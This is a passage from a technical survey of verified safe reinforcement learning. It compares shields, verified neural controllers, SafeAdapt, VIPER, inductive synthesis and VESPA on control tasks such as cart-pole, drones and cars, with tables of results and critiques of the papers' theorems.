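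The condition $i \le t+1$ ensures that the proof covers the rest of the episode, because the controller's remaining sequence from a state in $S_i$ is at least as long as the rest of the task. Unlike REVEL's bounded proofs, this one can't run out after a series of rejections, but it doesn't cover what happens after the episode.

If the shield rejects an action, the controller acts instead, using the rule for a step $i$ whose set contains the current state. The published algorithm takes the latest such step, which can leave the controller without a rule. For example, a car that has settled at 0.9 by step 20 of 100 is in every later set, including the last one, which has no next rule. A simple fix is to consider only steps up to the present one, and the safety proof works with this restriction.

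The permitted region is a narrow tube around the controller's path. With a perfect formula, no disturbance and a single starting state, each $S_i$ would ideally be a single point, so the network could barely deviate from that path. A more accurate model can therefore make the shield more restrictive. This does little harm while the controller imitates the network well, because the tube then surrounds the path the network would tend to take anyway.

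### Ten tasks

Wang and Zhu took six tasks from the SPICE experiments and added four. *CartPole* rewards balancing. *CartPoleMove* rewards moving the cart far from the centre but limits its position to 0.9 and the pole's angle to 0.2 radians, so the best policy runs close to both limits. *CartPoleSwing* rewards large angles up to a limit of 1.5 radians. *LALO20* is a seven-variable molecular network that starts near its unsafe region.

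They compared VELM with SPICE; SAC, an ordinary learning algorithm that ignores the safety requirement; and MBPPO-Lagrangian, which uses a learned model to limit expected violations. They dropped CRABS because it completed only about ten episodes a day. CRABS trains a network to mark out the safe region but cannot formally verify it.

The table shows the share of steps on which each shield acted, and VELM's computing time in seconds, averaged over five seeds.

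| Task | VELM shield acts | SPICE shield acts | Model | Network | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7% | 0% | 6.4 | 184.0 | 17.1 |
| ACC | 23% | 78% | 489.9 | 616.4 | 57.0 |
| Obstacle | 11% | 70% | 18.6 | 657.0 | 33.3 |
| Obstacle2 | 26% | 34% | 47.7 | 661.8 | 436.5 |
| Road2D | 3% | 18% | 19.8 | 884.0 | 62.0 |
| CarRacing | 17% | 44% | 41.2 | 648.3 | 209.4 |
| CartPole | 12% | 81% | 21.0 | 577.5 | 176.8 |
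| CartPoleMove | 16% | 55% | 13.3 | 302.1 | 384.5 |
| CartPoleSwing | 1% | 78% | 13.2 | 311.1 | 10.5 |
| LALO20 | 49% | 79% | 47.8 | 302.3 | 808.1 |

VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE overall, and it was safer than MBPPO-Lagrangian on every task. Wang and Zhu describe VELM's violations after the first policy as "nearly zero". They plot the violations as curves without counts, so readers can't easily tell which tasks account for the few that remain. On LALO20, SPICE was also almost free of violations.

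VELM earned about as much reward as SAC on every task except LALO20, where the shield chose almost half the actions. SPICE generally earned much less. In the plotted ACC episodes, the network alone would have braked too late and hit the car ahead. The controller sometimes had to intervene well before the end, or a crash would have become unavoidable.

Building shields took 27% of VELM's total computing time, compared with 87% for REVEL. On the two-dimensional road task, it took about a minute for VELM and more than five hours for REVEL. The machines, task versions and training lengths may differ, but such differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

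These tasks favour VELM because their dynamics follow fairly simple equations. The permitted formulas contain no conditions, so they would poorly describe a walking robot's foot hitting the ground. *Learning to Undo* (2025) makes the related criticism that relying on symbolic regression may limit VELM in large or highly random environments. VELM's largest task has seven variables, far fewer than RAMPS has handled.

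Wang and Zhu also adapt REVEL's performance bound, adding terms for the model's errors. As printed, the bound's first term shrinks when the gradient estimate becomes noisier. This must be a misprint, because the corresponding term in REVEL's bound grows with the noise.

### How far to trust the band

VELM's safety theorem has the same form as SPICE's but covers the whole task. The paper's formula for the permitted model error contains the same mistake as the SPICE paper's. As before, 95% safety over 100 steps requires a model error rate of about one in 2,000.

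VELM does not establish that the next state falls outside the band so rarely. The band covers the largest error seen so far, and the next error could be larger. If errors were independent and always came from the same distribution, then after about 5,800 new steps without a failure, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 2,000. But VELM fits the formula and measures the band on the same data, which makes the errors look smaller than they are. Each new network also visits different states, where the errors may be larger.

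CartPole shows how much larger the error can be outside the range of the data. If the pole never leaned more than 0.1 radians in the data, $\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ are nearly equal there, and a formula with $0.3\,\theta$ in place of $0.3\sin\theta$ would be wrong by at most 0.00005 per step. At 1.5 radians, the limit in CartPoleSwing, it would be wrong by 0.15, or 3,000 times as much, so a proof that assumed the smaller error would be invalid at that angle.

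The unprotected first policy makes this less likely, because a random policy soon lets the pole fall, so the data include large angles. The data that make the band trustworthy may therefore come from the failures that safe exploration is supposed to prevent. On a real machine, someone would have to obtain the data another way.

VELM refits its formula whenever a recorded step falls outside the band, but by then the agent has already acted on the faulty proof. If the noise is unbounded, the band keeps widening as data accumulate, until no controller passes verification. In ACC, where the other car's acceleration is random but bounded, fitting the model still took ten times as long as on any other task, probably because new data kept falling outside the band.

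### Growing a shield, then certifying it

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, test each new shield on separate data before using it. They assume a *linear Markov decision process*, in which the probability of landing in any set is a weighted sum of known features $\phi(s,a)$ of the state and action. The weights are unknown, and the physics need not be linear.

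Take a candidate region and ask how likely an action is to keep the agent inside it. The method estimates this probability from data and subtracts a margin:

$$\hat\theta^\top\phi(s,a) - \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top V^{-1}\phi(s,a)}.$$

The matrix $V$ records how often the data contain each feature, and $\beta$ sets the level of caution. If each feature marked a single state-action pair, the square root would be 1 for a pair the agent has never tried and 0.1 for one it has tried 99 times. The margin is therefore largest where data are scarce, while VELM's band has the same width everywhere.

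To grow a shield, the method starts with all the safe states and repeatedly deletes those with no sufficiently reliable action. The remaining states form a candidate region. Testing this region on the same data would make it look too good, because the deletions kept whatever looked safe in that data. The method therefore collects fresh data and tests the region once more, without changing it. The region replaces the current shield only if every state passes. Optionally, the method also requires the new region to contain the old one.

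With the confidence level set at 95%, an unsafe region passes a given test at most 5% of the time. More than 5% of accepted regions could still be unsafe. If every tentative region were unsafe, for example, every accepted one would be too. The risk of accepting an unsafe region also grows over repeated updates, and Hashimoto and colleagues leave a more precise analysis of it to future work.

The method needs a safe initial region with known safe actions, so unlike VELM, it protects the first policy. The certification runs are harder to protect. Hashimoto and colleagues require these runs to use a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the current shield. The initial shield would qualify, but it would gather data only from the initial region. A frozen copy of the current shield would probably also be valid if the data were new, though Hashimoto and colleagues don't argue this.

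They tested the method with two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, on a version of mountain-car with two state variables and three actions. With a shield, the number of training runs free of violations rose from 9 of 30 to all 30 for each algorithm. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with DQN and fell from 23 to 20 with SARSA.

The theorem doesn't apply to this test. In the simulated car, every action has one certain outcome, and there are infinitely many outcomes. A weighted sum of the 108 features can represent at most 108 of them. The theorem also subtracts a correction for dividing the states into a grid. With the published grid and features, the correction is more than 60. Since a probability is at most 1, no state would be certified. The experiment used a hand-tuned margin instead, so the clean runs are evidence for the tuned shield, not for the certification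 test.

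## Certifying the network itself: SafeAdapt and verified neural controllers

REVEL verifies programs because verifying networks inside a training loop looked infeasible in 2020. Anderson and colleagues cited the half-hour failures described earlier as evidence, but suggested that incremental verification might reduce the computation needed for repeated proofs by reusing work from previous ones. Researchers have since tried two ways to do without the program. One is to train networks that a verifier can analyze. The other is to prove that every network whose weights lie within a given box is safe, then keep the weights inside that box during training.

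### Training a network to be verifiable

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, put a verifier inside the training loop. They aim to train a neural controller and prove that it stays safe for the first $K$ steps from every state in a given starting region. The environment model is also a neural network, which is small and approximates the known equations of motion.

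The verifier, α,β-CROWN, takes a box of starting states and computes a box that is sure to contain every state the controller can reach $k$ steps later. Its calculation is differentiable, so it also shows how the box would change if each weight of the controller moved slightly. (VELM has to estimate this by trial.) Training can therefore push the box away from danger directly. If the reachable values of some variable run from $l$ to $u$, and the unsafe values run from $a$ to $b$, the penalty is

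$$\max(u-a,\,0)\cdot\max(b-l,\,0),$$

which is zero when the two ranges don't overlap. Wu and colleagues add this penalty, with a weight, to the loss of an ordinary safe learning algorithm.

Training starts with a short horizon and lengthens it. Suppose the car's network always accelerates fully, in still air, from a speed between 0 and 0.1. After nine steps the speed is at most 1, so the network has passed every check so far. After ten steps the box is $[1, 1.1]$. If speeds from 1 to 2 are unsafe, the penalty is $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, and the next updates make the network accelerate less at high speeds. The network has to learn only this change, because its first nine steps are already safe.

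However, a longer horizon can undo earlier progress. A car that breaks the limit at step 10 and brakes again by step 40 would pass a check of step 40 alone. At the end of each phase, Wu and colleagues therefore store the starting regions that came close to danger and keep penalizing violations from those regions at the earlier steps.

### Reusing the last box

Checking 20 steps means joining 20 copies of the controller and the model into one very deep network, which soon exhausts a graphics card's memory. Wu and colleagues divide the horizon into blocks. The box at the end of each block becomes the starting box for the next, and the training signal passes back through the last block only.

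Each new starting box brings back some of the wrapping effect that Taylor models avoid, and blocks of several steps need fewer boxes than single steps. Blocks also help when training gets stuck because changing one action isn't enough. If a drone is one step from an obstacle and flying towards it, changing the last action won't prevent a crash, but changing the last five might.

The table gives the seconds needed for 20 rounds of training on one cell of the starting region, using a desktop computer with a single graphics card.

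| Task | Steps checked | With reuse | Without reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 20 | 24.8 | 185.5 |
| Vehicle avoidance | 20 | 25.5 | 187.1 |
| Flat quadrotor | 20 | 19.6 | 152.1 |
| 3D quadrotor | 8 | 49.9 | 403.6 |

Reuse makes training seven to eight times faster at these horizons but makes little difference at five steps. On the 3D quadrotor, increasing the horizon from six steps to eight raised the training time from 61.6 seconds to 403.6 without reuse, but only from 31.9 to 49.9 with it.

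One or two seconds per round is far less than half an hour without a result, but it covers only a single cell. The verifier usually has to split the starting region into many cells to get tight bounds. At the finest permitted size, the lane-following region would contain 12,800 cells, and the same calculation for the 3D quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, gives about $10^{16}$. The method therefore splits only where splitting seems likely to help, and the graphics card can process cells in parallel.

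### Several controllers

Training in this way doesn't guarantee that the final proof will succeed. When the proof fails for some starting states, Wu and colleagues keep the controller for the states where it succeeds and group the rest by the kind of violation. With two obstacles, there could be three groups: states from which the drone may hit one obstacle, the other, or both. They train a copy of the controller further on each group, verify it, and repeat until every starting state has a controller with a proof. Like VELM's search, this loop isn't guaranteed to terminate.

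The result resembles one of REVEL's programs, a list of conditions with a rule for each, except that each rule is a neural network. Unlike in REVEL, the agent chooses its controller once, based on the starting state, and keeps it for the whole episode. The verifier therefore never has to follow a box across the border between two rules, which is why piecewise linear programs take so much computation to verify. Drones that start in different places can also pass an obstacle on different sides without any single network having to represent both routes.

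### Five tasks

In *lane following*, a car must stay near the middle of its lane and below a speed limit. In *vehicle avoidance*, it must reach a goal among five moving obstacles. In the other tasks, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) flies in a vertical plane among fixed or moving obstacles, or in three dimensions among fixed ones. Wu and colleagues compared their method with six safe learning algorithms that don't train for verification. "Steps proved" is the longest horizon for which every starting state has a proof.

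| Task | State variables | Steps proved | Best rival's steps | Starts proved with one controller | Reward | Best rival's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 100% | 214 | 383 |
| Vehicle avoidance | 4 | 50 | 13 | 99.0% | 401 | 393 |
| Flat quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 97.6% | 401 | 411 |
| Flat quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 96.9% | 364 | 374 |
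| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 15 | 4 | 74.7% | 122 | 145 |

Safety cost little reward on three tasks. On the 3D quadrotor it cost about a sixth, and on lane following nearly half.

The rival algorithms' results partly vindicate Anderson and colleagues. With moving obstacles, one of these algorithms produced a controller that stayed safe for a 500-step episode from 99.7% of the sampled starting states. But the verifier could prove 50 steps of safety for 0.0% of them. So a good verifier can still fail on a network that wasn't trained for verification, even if the network is nearly always safe. Much of the progress since 2020 has come from training networks to be easier to verify.

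The proofs cover only a short part of each episode. A quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps are one second of a ten-second episode and 15 steps are 0.3 seconds. For the rest of the episode, the evidence comes from sampling. Wu and colleagues ran their controllers from ten million random starting states per task and saw no violation in 500 steps. If the samples are independent, the share of unsafe starting states is very likely below three in ten million. This is strong evidence, but it isn't a worst-case guarantee.

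The proofs also depend on the learned model. Its equations include no disturbance or error band, so the proofs apply only to the small network that stands in for the drone. REVEL's $P^\#$ and VELM's formula both allow for error. Adding a similar band here would make the boxes grow faster and probably shorten the horizons.

### The policies run on the way

Wu and colleagues don't guarantee that the policies run during training are safe. The verifier's result feeds into the loss, but nothing stops an unverified network from acting. A phase can also end without a proof when its allotted rounds run out, and a proof from an early phase may cover only a few steps of a much longer episode. Although the verifier runs throughout training, the guarantee comes from a separate verification at the end. Running unverified controllers does no harm in a simulator, but on a real drone they could crash.

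*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) has the same limitation but aims for a longer guarantee. Its controllers come with a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like measure that must fall at every step until the system comes to rest. Proving this decrease for one step from every state in a region shows that the system will eventually settle from anywhere in that region. During training, the method splits the region into smaller pieces, which tightens the bounds and makes the network easier to verify. The final verification starts from those pieces to save time, but it still happens after training.

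To make every policy used during training safe this way, the agent would have to wait for a proof after each update before acting again. It would also need a safe fallback for when a proof failed.

### Proving a box of weights

SafeAdapt (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoids repeated proofs by verifying once, before the weights start to change. It applies to an agent that has learned one task safely and must now adapt to another while remaining safe on the first.

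The method takes as input a rule that labels an action unsafe in a given state if the action could lead to an unsafe state on the next step. It then lists every state of the old task in which at least one action is unsafe. A policy counts as safe if its preferred action is safe in all of these states.

SafeAdapt uses *interval bound propagation* to check many networks at once. It replaces each weight with an interval and carries the intervals through the network. For example, suppose a network has one hidden neuron and an input of 1. The neuron's value is $h = \mathrm{relu}(w)$, the score of the safe action is $vh$ and the score of the unsafe action is $uh$. The current weights are $w = 1$, $v = 2$ and $u = 1$, so the safe action scores higher, 2 to 1.

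If every weight can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, then $h$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the safe score is at least $1.9 \times 0.9 = 1.71$, and the unsafe score is at most $1.1 \times 1.1 = 1.21$. This calculation certifies all of the infinitely many networks in this box, because the safe action scores higher in each one.

If the weights can move by up to 0.3, the safe action's lowest score is $1.7 \times 0.7 = 1.19$ and the unsafe action's highest score is $1.3 \times 1.3 = 1.69$, so the proof fails. Yet all these networks are safe, because both scores use the same $h$ and $v$ is always larger than $u$. The calculation combines a low $h$ for one action with a high $h$ for the other, which cannot happen in a single network. This imprecision accumulates from layer to layer, so deeper networks tend to get smaller boxes.

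SafeAdapt searches for the largest box it can certify around the old policy, with a separate width for each weight. Comparing scores gives no useful gradient for this search, so the method uses the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has $M$ safe actions and their total probability exceeds $M/(M+1)$, at least one of them must be more likely than any unsafe action. For instance, if two safe actions have a total probability above 2/3, at least one has a probability above 1/3, and every unsafe action has a probability below 1/3. The condition is stricter than necessary. For example, a single safe action with a probability of 0.25 is more likely than any of four unsafe actions with 0.1875 each, but it does not meet the condition, which requires more than 0.5 when there is one safe action.

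The agent then trains on the new task with PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm. After every update, SafeAdapt clips each weight to its interval:

$$\theta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\hat\theta,\ \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha,\ \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\big),$$

where $\hat\theta$ are the weights the update proposes and $\alpha$ are the permitted changes. Verification takes no further time during training. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Wicker (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, developed the underlying method for machine learning models in general, and also applied it to the fine-tuning of foundation models. Because the certificate covers the box, it doesn't matter which data or algorithm produced an update.

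### How this differs from REVEL's boxes

REVEL also clips its updates to a certified box, but its boxes contain the parameters of a linear rule, which has only eight weights for a robot with four state variables and two actions. The network for SafeAdapt's smallest task has more than 5,500 weights, and another of its networks has about 73,000. SafeAdapt can handle so many because it proves much less about each policy. REVEL's verifier must follow the system through time under a worst-case model, whereas SafeAdapt checks a single decision in each listed state and does not use the dynamics.

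The labels account for the dynamics only one step ahead. This is enough on a grid, where an agent beside a hole can always walk away, but not for a system with momentum. The robot in the SPICE example was in a safe state but moving too fast to stop before the limit, and one-step labels would allow the action that put it there. Ruling out that action requires knowing from which states a violation is unavoidable, and computing an invariant or a winning region identifies them. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield for this purpose.

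REVEL computes a new box before each step, whereas SafeAdapt uses one box throughout. Anisimov and colleagues don't try it, but SafeAdapt could probably compute new boxes too, since every policy in a certified box meets the condition for building another box around that policy. A chain of overlapping boxes would let the network move further while remaining safe on the old task, though each box would require a new calculation.

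### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

In *Frozen Lake*, the agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into holes. In *Poisoned Apple*, it collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. The holes and apples are in different places in the new task. The comparison includes unrestricted training and *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), a common remedy for forgetting. EWC penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task, but a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

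The table shows averages over ten runs, after adaptation. "Safe choices" is the share of listed states in which the preferred action is safe.

| Task and method | Safe choices, old task | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
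| Poisoned Apple, unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt kept the agent safe without reducing its performance on the new task. The network's input includes the task number, so it can treat the same square differently in each task. EWC made an unsafe choice in 6% of the listed states, but 40% of its episodes were unsafe because one bad choice on the usual path makes the whole episode unsafe. The test used only one penalty strength for EWC, and a stronger penalty might have preserved more of the earlier behavior.

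On Poisoned Apple, no method's agent ate a poisoned apple in the old task, so the certificate made a difference only in states the agent didn't visit. Before adapting, the policy earned 1.96 on the old task. After adapting with SafeAdapt, it earned less than half of that, because a policy can stay safe after losing the ability to collect apples.

Anisimov and colleagues also tested larger lakes. On 4×4, 6×6 and 8×8 grids, SafeAdapt was always safe in the old task, while EWC had safe episodes in 30%, 10% and 12% of runs. SafeAdapt's success in the new task fell from 100% to 88% on the largest grid. The 12% and 88% figures, with their published standard deviations, fit eight runs better than the stated ten. If there were eight, the drop in SafeAdapt's success reflects a single failed run.

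### What the certificate leaves out

The theorem covers only the old task. The agent acts in the new task while it adapts, and nothing in the method keeps it out of the new task's holes. This is the most serious limit for safe exploration, because the agent doesn't yet know what is dangerous in the new task.

Even in the old task, the theorem assumes that the agent always takes its preferred action. But PPO explores by sampling actions according to their probabilities. If a policy gives the only safe action a probability of 0.6, that action is the preferred one, but the agent still takes an unsafe action 40% of the time during exploration. The Frozen Lake experiments also added a bonus for randomness during adaptation. So "safe at every iteration" means that each policy would be safe if training stopped there and the policy were run on the old task without exploration.

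The list of states must be complete, so the method works only on finite tasks or continuous ones divided into a grid. The old policy must also already be safe. Anisimov and colleagues make it safe through ordinary training followed by extra training on the labels, and the certificate does not cover this training. Finally, the box may contain no policy that performs well on the new task.

Within those limits, SafeAdapt has a clear advantage over a shield because the finished network needs no monitor, model or backup program when it performs the old task. Anisimov and colleagues also point out that a shield can hide forgetting, since the agent appears safe while its network proposes worse and worse actions.

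### Could a network be the shield?

REVEL's safety argument needs a backup policy that comes with a proof, but that policy doesn't have to be a program, so a verified network could be used instead. The Lyapunov method looks the most suitable, because the system never leaves a region in which the energy always falls, and that region can serve as the invariant $\phi$. Wu and colleagues' controllers could also work if their boxes for successive steps were used as VELM uses its flowpipe. But the protection would run out after 15 to 80 steps, and someone would first have to add disturbances to the model. None of these papers tests such a combination.

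A network might make a better shield than a few linear rules on a task like the 3D quadrotor, which probably has more variables than REVEL's verifier could handle. For longer episodes with disturbances, linear rules have the better record so far, since VELM has used them to verify whole tasks. Either way, the agent needs a verified backup while it learns, because none of these methods certifies a network while it explores a task it hasn't yet mastered.

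## Programs verified only after training: VIPER, inductive synthesis and VESPA

A verified backup protects an agent that learns on a real machine. Crashes in a simulator do no harm, so designers can let the agent explore freely there and prove the trained policy safe at the end. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) divides formal methods for robots in the same way, into those that shape a policy during training and those that verify it afterwards.

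### A decision tree that copies a network

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a trained neural network and then verifies the tree. The network does not need to be verified because only the tree is deployed.

DAgger can produce such a tree, but in its plain form every wrongly copied action counts the same. Some mistakes matter far more than others. VIPER therefore gives each state a weight that measures how much the agent could lose there:

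$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

$V(s)$ is the total reward from following the network from state $s$ onwards. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward from first taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the network.

Suppose the car can only accelerate fully or brake fully. At a speed of 0.3, the wrong choice adds 2 steps. At 0.95, the wrong choice makes the car break the speed limit, which carries a penalty of 100. The weights are 2 and 100, so an example at 0.95 counts fifty times as much as one at 0.3.

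The rest of the loop follows DAgger, with the network as the expert. Before fitting each new tree, VIPER resamples the examples with probabilities proportional to their weights, so a standard tree-fitting algorithm concentrates on the critical states. After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

A network trained with a policy gradient method may not estimate $Q$. In that case, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability, which is a good substitute only if the network is more confident in states where the choice of action matters more.

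They also construct an example in which counting mistakes selects the wrong imitation of the expert. An agent walks along a corridor with a large prize behind a side door near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The expert walks left and turns in at the door. Counting mistakes selects "always go left", which differs from the expert in only one state but earns nothing. The weighted error correctly selects "always go right", which differs from the expert in almost every state but earns nearly the full prize.

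Ross and colleagues bounded DAgger's extra cost by $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ could grow with the episode length $T$. Replacing $\epsilon$ with the weighted error removes $u$, so the bound grows only in proportion to $T$ as long as the copy is accurate in the critical states. The theorem requires a convex loss, which decision trees don't have, so it doesn't strictly cover VIPER.

The weighting makes the trees much smaller. On the video game Pong, with positions and speeds as input instead of images, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger's needed 7,967. VIPER's trees are still larger than necessary, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) raises the more basic problem that the tree performs poorly whenever no tree can approximate the network well. For a simulated running robot, VIPER found a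 tree that scored 4,014 to the network's 4,189, but the tree had 9,757 nodes, and Bastani and colleagues report no proof for it.

### What Bastani and colleagues proved

The strongest result concerns a toy version of Pong in which a paddle must keep a bouncing ball from passing the bottom edge of the screen. A decision tree with 31 nodes had played perfectly in 50 test games. To prove that it never loses, Bastani and colleagues used the solver Z3 to check that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies after each return, so the proof covers games of any length.

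The check failed because the paddle can swing back and forth and miss the ball when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. The original network didn't make this mistake, so the copying had introduced it. Adding one node to the tree fixed the fault, as did lengthening the paddle slightly, and Z3 then proved both versions correct. Each check took less than five seconds.

A tree with three nodes kept a pole balanced on a cart in every test. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the tree does so for the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of the motion with no allowance for error. Bastani and colleagues also proved, in 3.9 seconds, that a different tree brings the cart and pole to rest from anywhere in a small region around the upright position. That tree copied a classical controller because neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable.

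They compared speed with a network verifier, Reluplex, on a simpler property called *robustness*, which is how far the input can change before the policy chooses a different action. For the 769-node Pong tree, the calculation took under 2.9 seconds at each of five states. For a neural network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of those states and had no answer for the fifth after an hour. The tree was not extracted from that network, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Robustness is also a much weaker property than safety, since a policy can choose the same bad action for all nearby inputs.

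### A nearly perfect score can hide failures

Ten steps of the cart-pole task last about a fifth of a second. König and colleagues, who developed VESPA, checked such trees over 200 steps. They used VIPER to extract 21 new trees and trained others directly, then selected three of each kind with nearly perfect average scores. All six passed a ten-step check, but none passed a 200-step check, and for one of them the proof ended after 27 steps.

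A failed proof can be a false alarm, because the verifier's boxes contain states the system never reaches. So König and colleagues also ran each of the 21 VIPER trees from 100 million random starting states. Twenty failed within 200 steps from at least one start. One of the nearly perfect trees failed from only 12 starts, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of finding a failure.

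In this task, every step before a failure earns one point, so the score measures exactly what the safety requirement specifies. The average score over sampled episodes still did not reveal the failures.

### Inductive synthesis: a program and an invariant for a trained network

A copy that is simple enough to verify may perform worse than the network. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, keep the network in use and add a verified program as a shield that overrides it when necessary. They add the shield after training, whereas REVEL uses a similar one during training.

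The program is a linear rule, or several linear rules with conditions. For a pendulum with angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, the method produced the rule $a = -12.05\eta - 5.87\omega$. It fits a rule by random nudges, as VELM does, but compares the nudged versions in simulation instead of verifying them. It then moves the rule towards the version that acts more like the network, with a large penalty for unsafe states.

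To prove the rule safe, the method searches for a polynomial $E$ of the state variables that meets three conditions:

1. $E$ is positive in every unsafe state;
2. $E$ is zero or negative in every starting state;
3. $E$ never rises from one step to the next.

If $E$ starts at or below zero, it stays there, so the states with $E \le 0$ form an inductive invariant. For the car with $a = -v$ in still air, $E = v^2 - 0.01$ meets all three conditions and gives the invariant $[-0.1, 0.1]$. $E = v^2 - 1$ also meets them and gives the larger invariant $[-1, 1]$, which REVEL's verifier misses.

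Zhu and colleagues say these conditions also handle disturbances, but the third, as printed, is too strict to do so. Gusts can push a stationary car to a speed of 0.01 and then back to rest. $E$ may not rise on either step, so it would have to be the same at both speeds. The same argument applies to every pair of neighbouring speeds within $[-0.1, 0.1]$, so only a constant polynomial satisfies the condition. An invariant needs only the weaker condition that any step from a state with $E \le 0$ ends in another such state.

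### The counterexample loop

A single linear rule may not be provably safe from every starting state. The method then builds a list of rules:

1. Pick a starting state that no proof covers yet. This is the *counterexample*.
2. Fit a rule to the network and try to prove it safe from all the starting states.
3. If the proof fails, halve the size of the region around the counterexample from which the rule must be safe, and fit and prove again.
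4. When a proof succeeds, add the rule and its invariant to the list.
5. Stop when the invariants together contain every starting state. Otherwise, return to step 1.

One test system was a spring-like oscillator with position $x$ and velocity $y$. The method first found the rule $0.39x - 1.41y$, whose invariant did not contain the starting state (2.249, 2). It then used that state as a counterexample to find a second rule, $0.88x - 2.34y$, and the two invariants together covered every starting state. The finished program uses whichever rule's invariant contains the current state.

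The loop has no guarantee of ending, because the region around a counterexample can keep shrinking without a successful proof.

### Results on 15 tasks

Zhu and colleagues tested each network in 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps. On seven of the 15 tasks, the network never failed and the shield never acted. The table shows the other eight. The last two columns give the average number of steps the system took to settle (fewer is better).

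| Task | State variables | Failures without shield | Rules | Seconds to build shield | Shield interventions | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 2 | 67 | 185 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 3 | 1,107 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| CartPole | 4 | 47 | 4 | 998 | 1,799 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving | 4 | 61 | 1 | 185 | 236 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
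| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 1 | 183 | 64 | 375.3 | 643.5 |
| 4-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 4 | 609 | 8 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1 | 1,217 | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 1 | 618 | 93,703 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shield prevented every failure and rarely had to act. Each task involved five million decisions, and even the oscillator's shield overrode fewer than 2% of them. About a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary. Checking each action increased the running time by 21% on the oscillator and by 2% to 10% on the other tasks.

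The shielded network settled faster than the program alone on all 15 tasks, and about three times as fast on CartPole and self-driving. VIPER loses this advantage because it discards the network.

The oscillator has 18 variables, which is a lot for a formal method, although 16 of them belong to a filter that smooths its signal. Higher-degree polynomials usually give larger invariants, and so fewer interventions, but they take longer to find and evaluate. For the 8-car platoon, the search finished with degrees of 2 and 4 but found nothing within two hours with a degree of 8. For the pendulum, a degree of 2 was too low to produce an invariant.

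The network also helped find the program. When Zhu and colleagues tried to train a linear rule for the pendulum directly, with the control force limited to a narrow range, neither reinforcement learning nor random search found a safe one. Their method quickly found one by imitating a trained network. This is a reason to let a network learn freely first, even if the aim is a simple program.

A separate shield is also easy to replace when conditions change. After Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole in CartPole by 15 centimetres, an existing network failed in 3 of 1,000 runs. Building a new shield for it took four minutes, while training a network of that size took at least 25. But when they added an obstacle to the self-driving task, the new shield had to intervene 108,320 times because the network had never learned to avoid the obstacle.

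### VESPA: retraining from failed proofs

A failed proof shows where a policy may go wrong, and VESPA uses that information for further training. It starts with a decision tree that a policy gradient method has trained directly, without a network to copy, and repeats three steps:

1. *Verify.* Follow boxes of states from the starting region until one of them touches the unsafe region or the proof is complete.
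2. *Trace back.* Take the unsafe part of that box and undo the recorded actions one by one to find the states that led there.
3. *Retrain.* Start half of the training episodes in those earlier states and the other half in normal starting states.

On CartPole, VESPA traces failures back ten steps and accepts a retrained tree only if its proof reaches at least as far as before.

Tracing back from a violation gives the policy a chance to avoid it. Suppose the car's tree always accelerates fully, and the verifier finds a violation at a speed of 1.05. Training from that state would be useless because the violation has already happened. Five steps earlier, the speed was 0.55, and the car can still avoid the violation by easing off. Ordinary training might rarely visit the states that lead to a violation, since only 12 starts in 100 million led to a failure for the tree described earlier.

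König and colleagues also ran the loop with every episode starting normally, to measure how much the failures help. The table compares the two versions. The CartPole figure is the average number of steps, out of 200, that the verifier could prove safe. On MountainCarContinuous, a version of mountain-car, a run counts if its final policy provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position.

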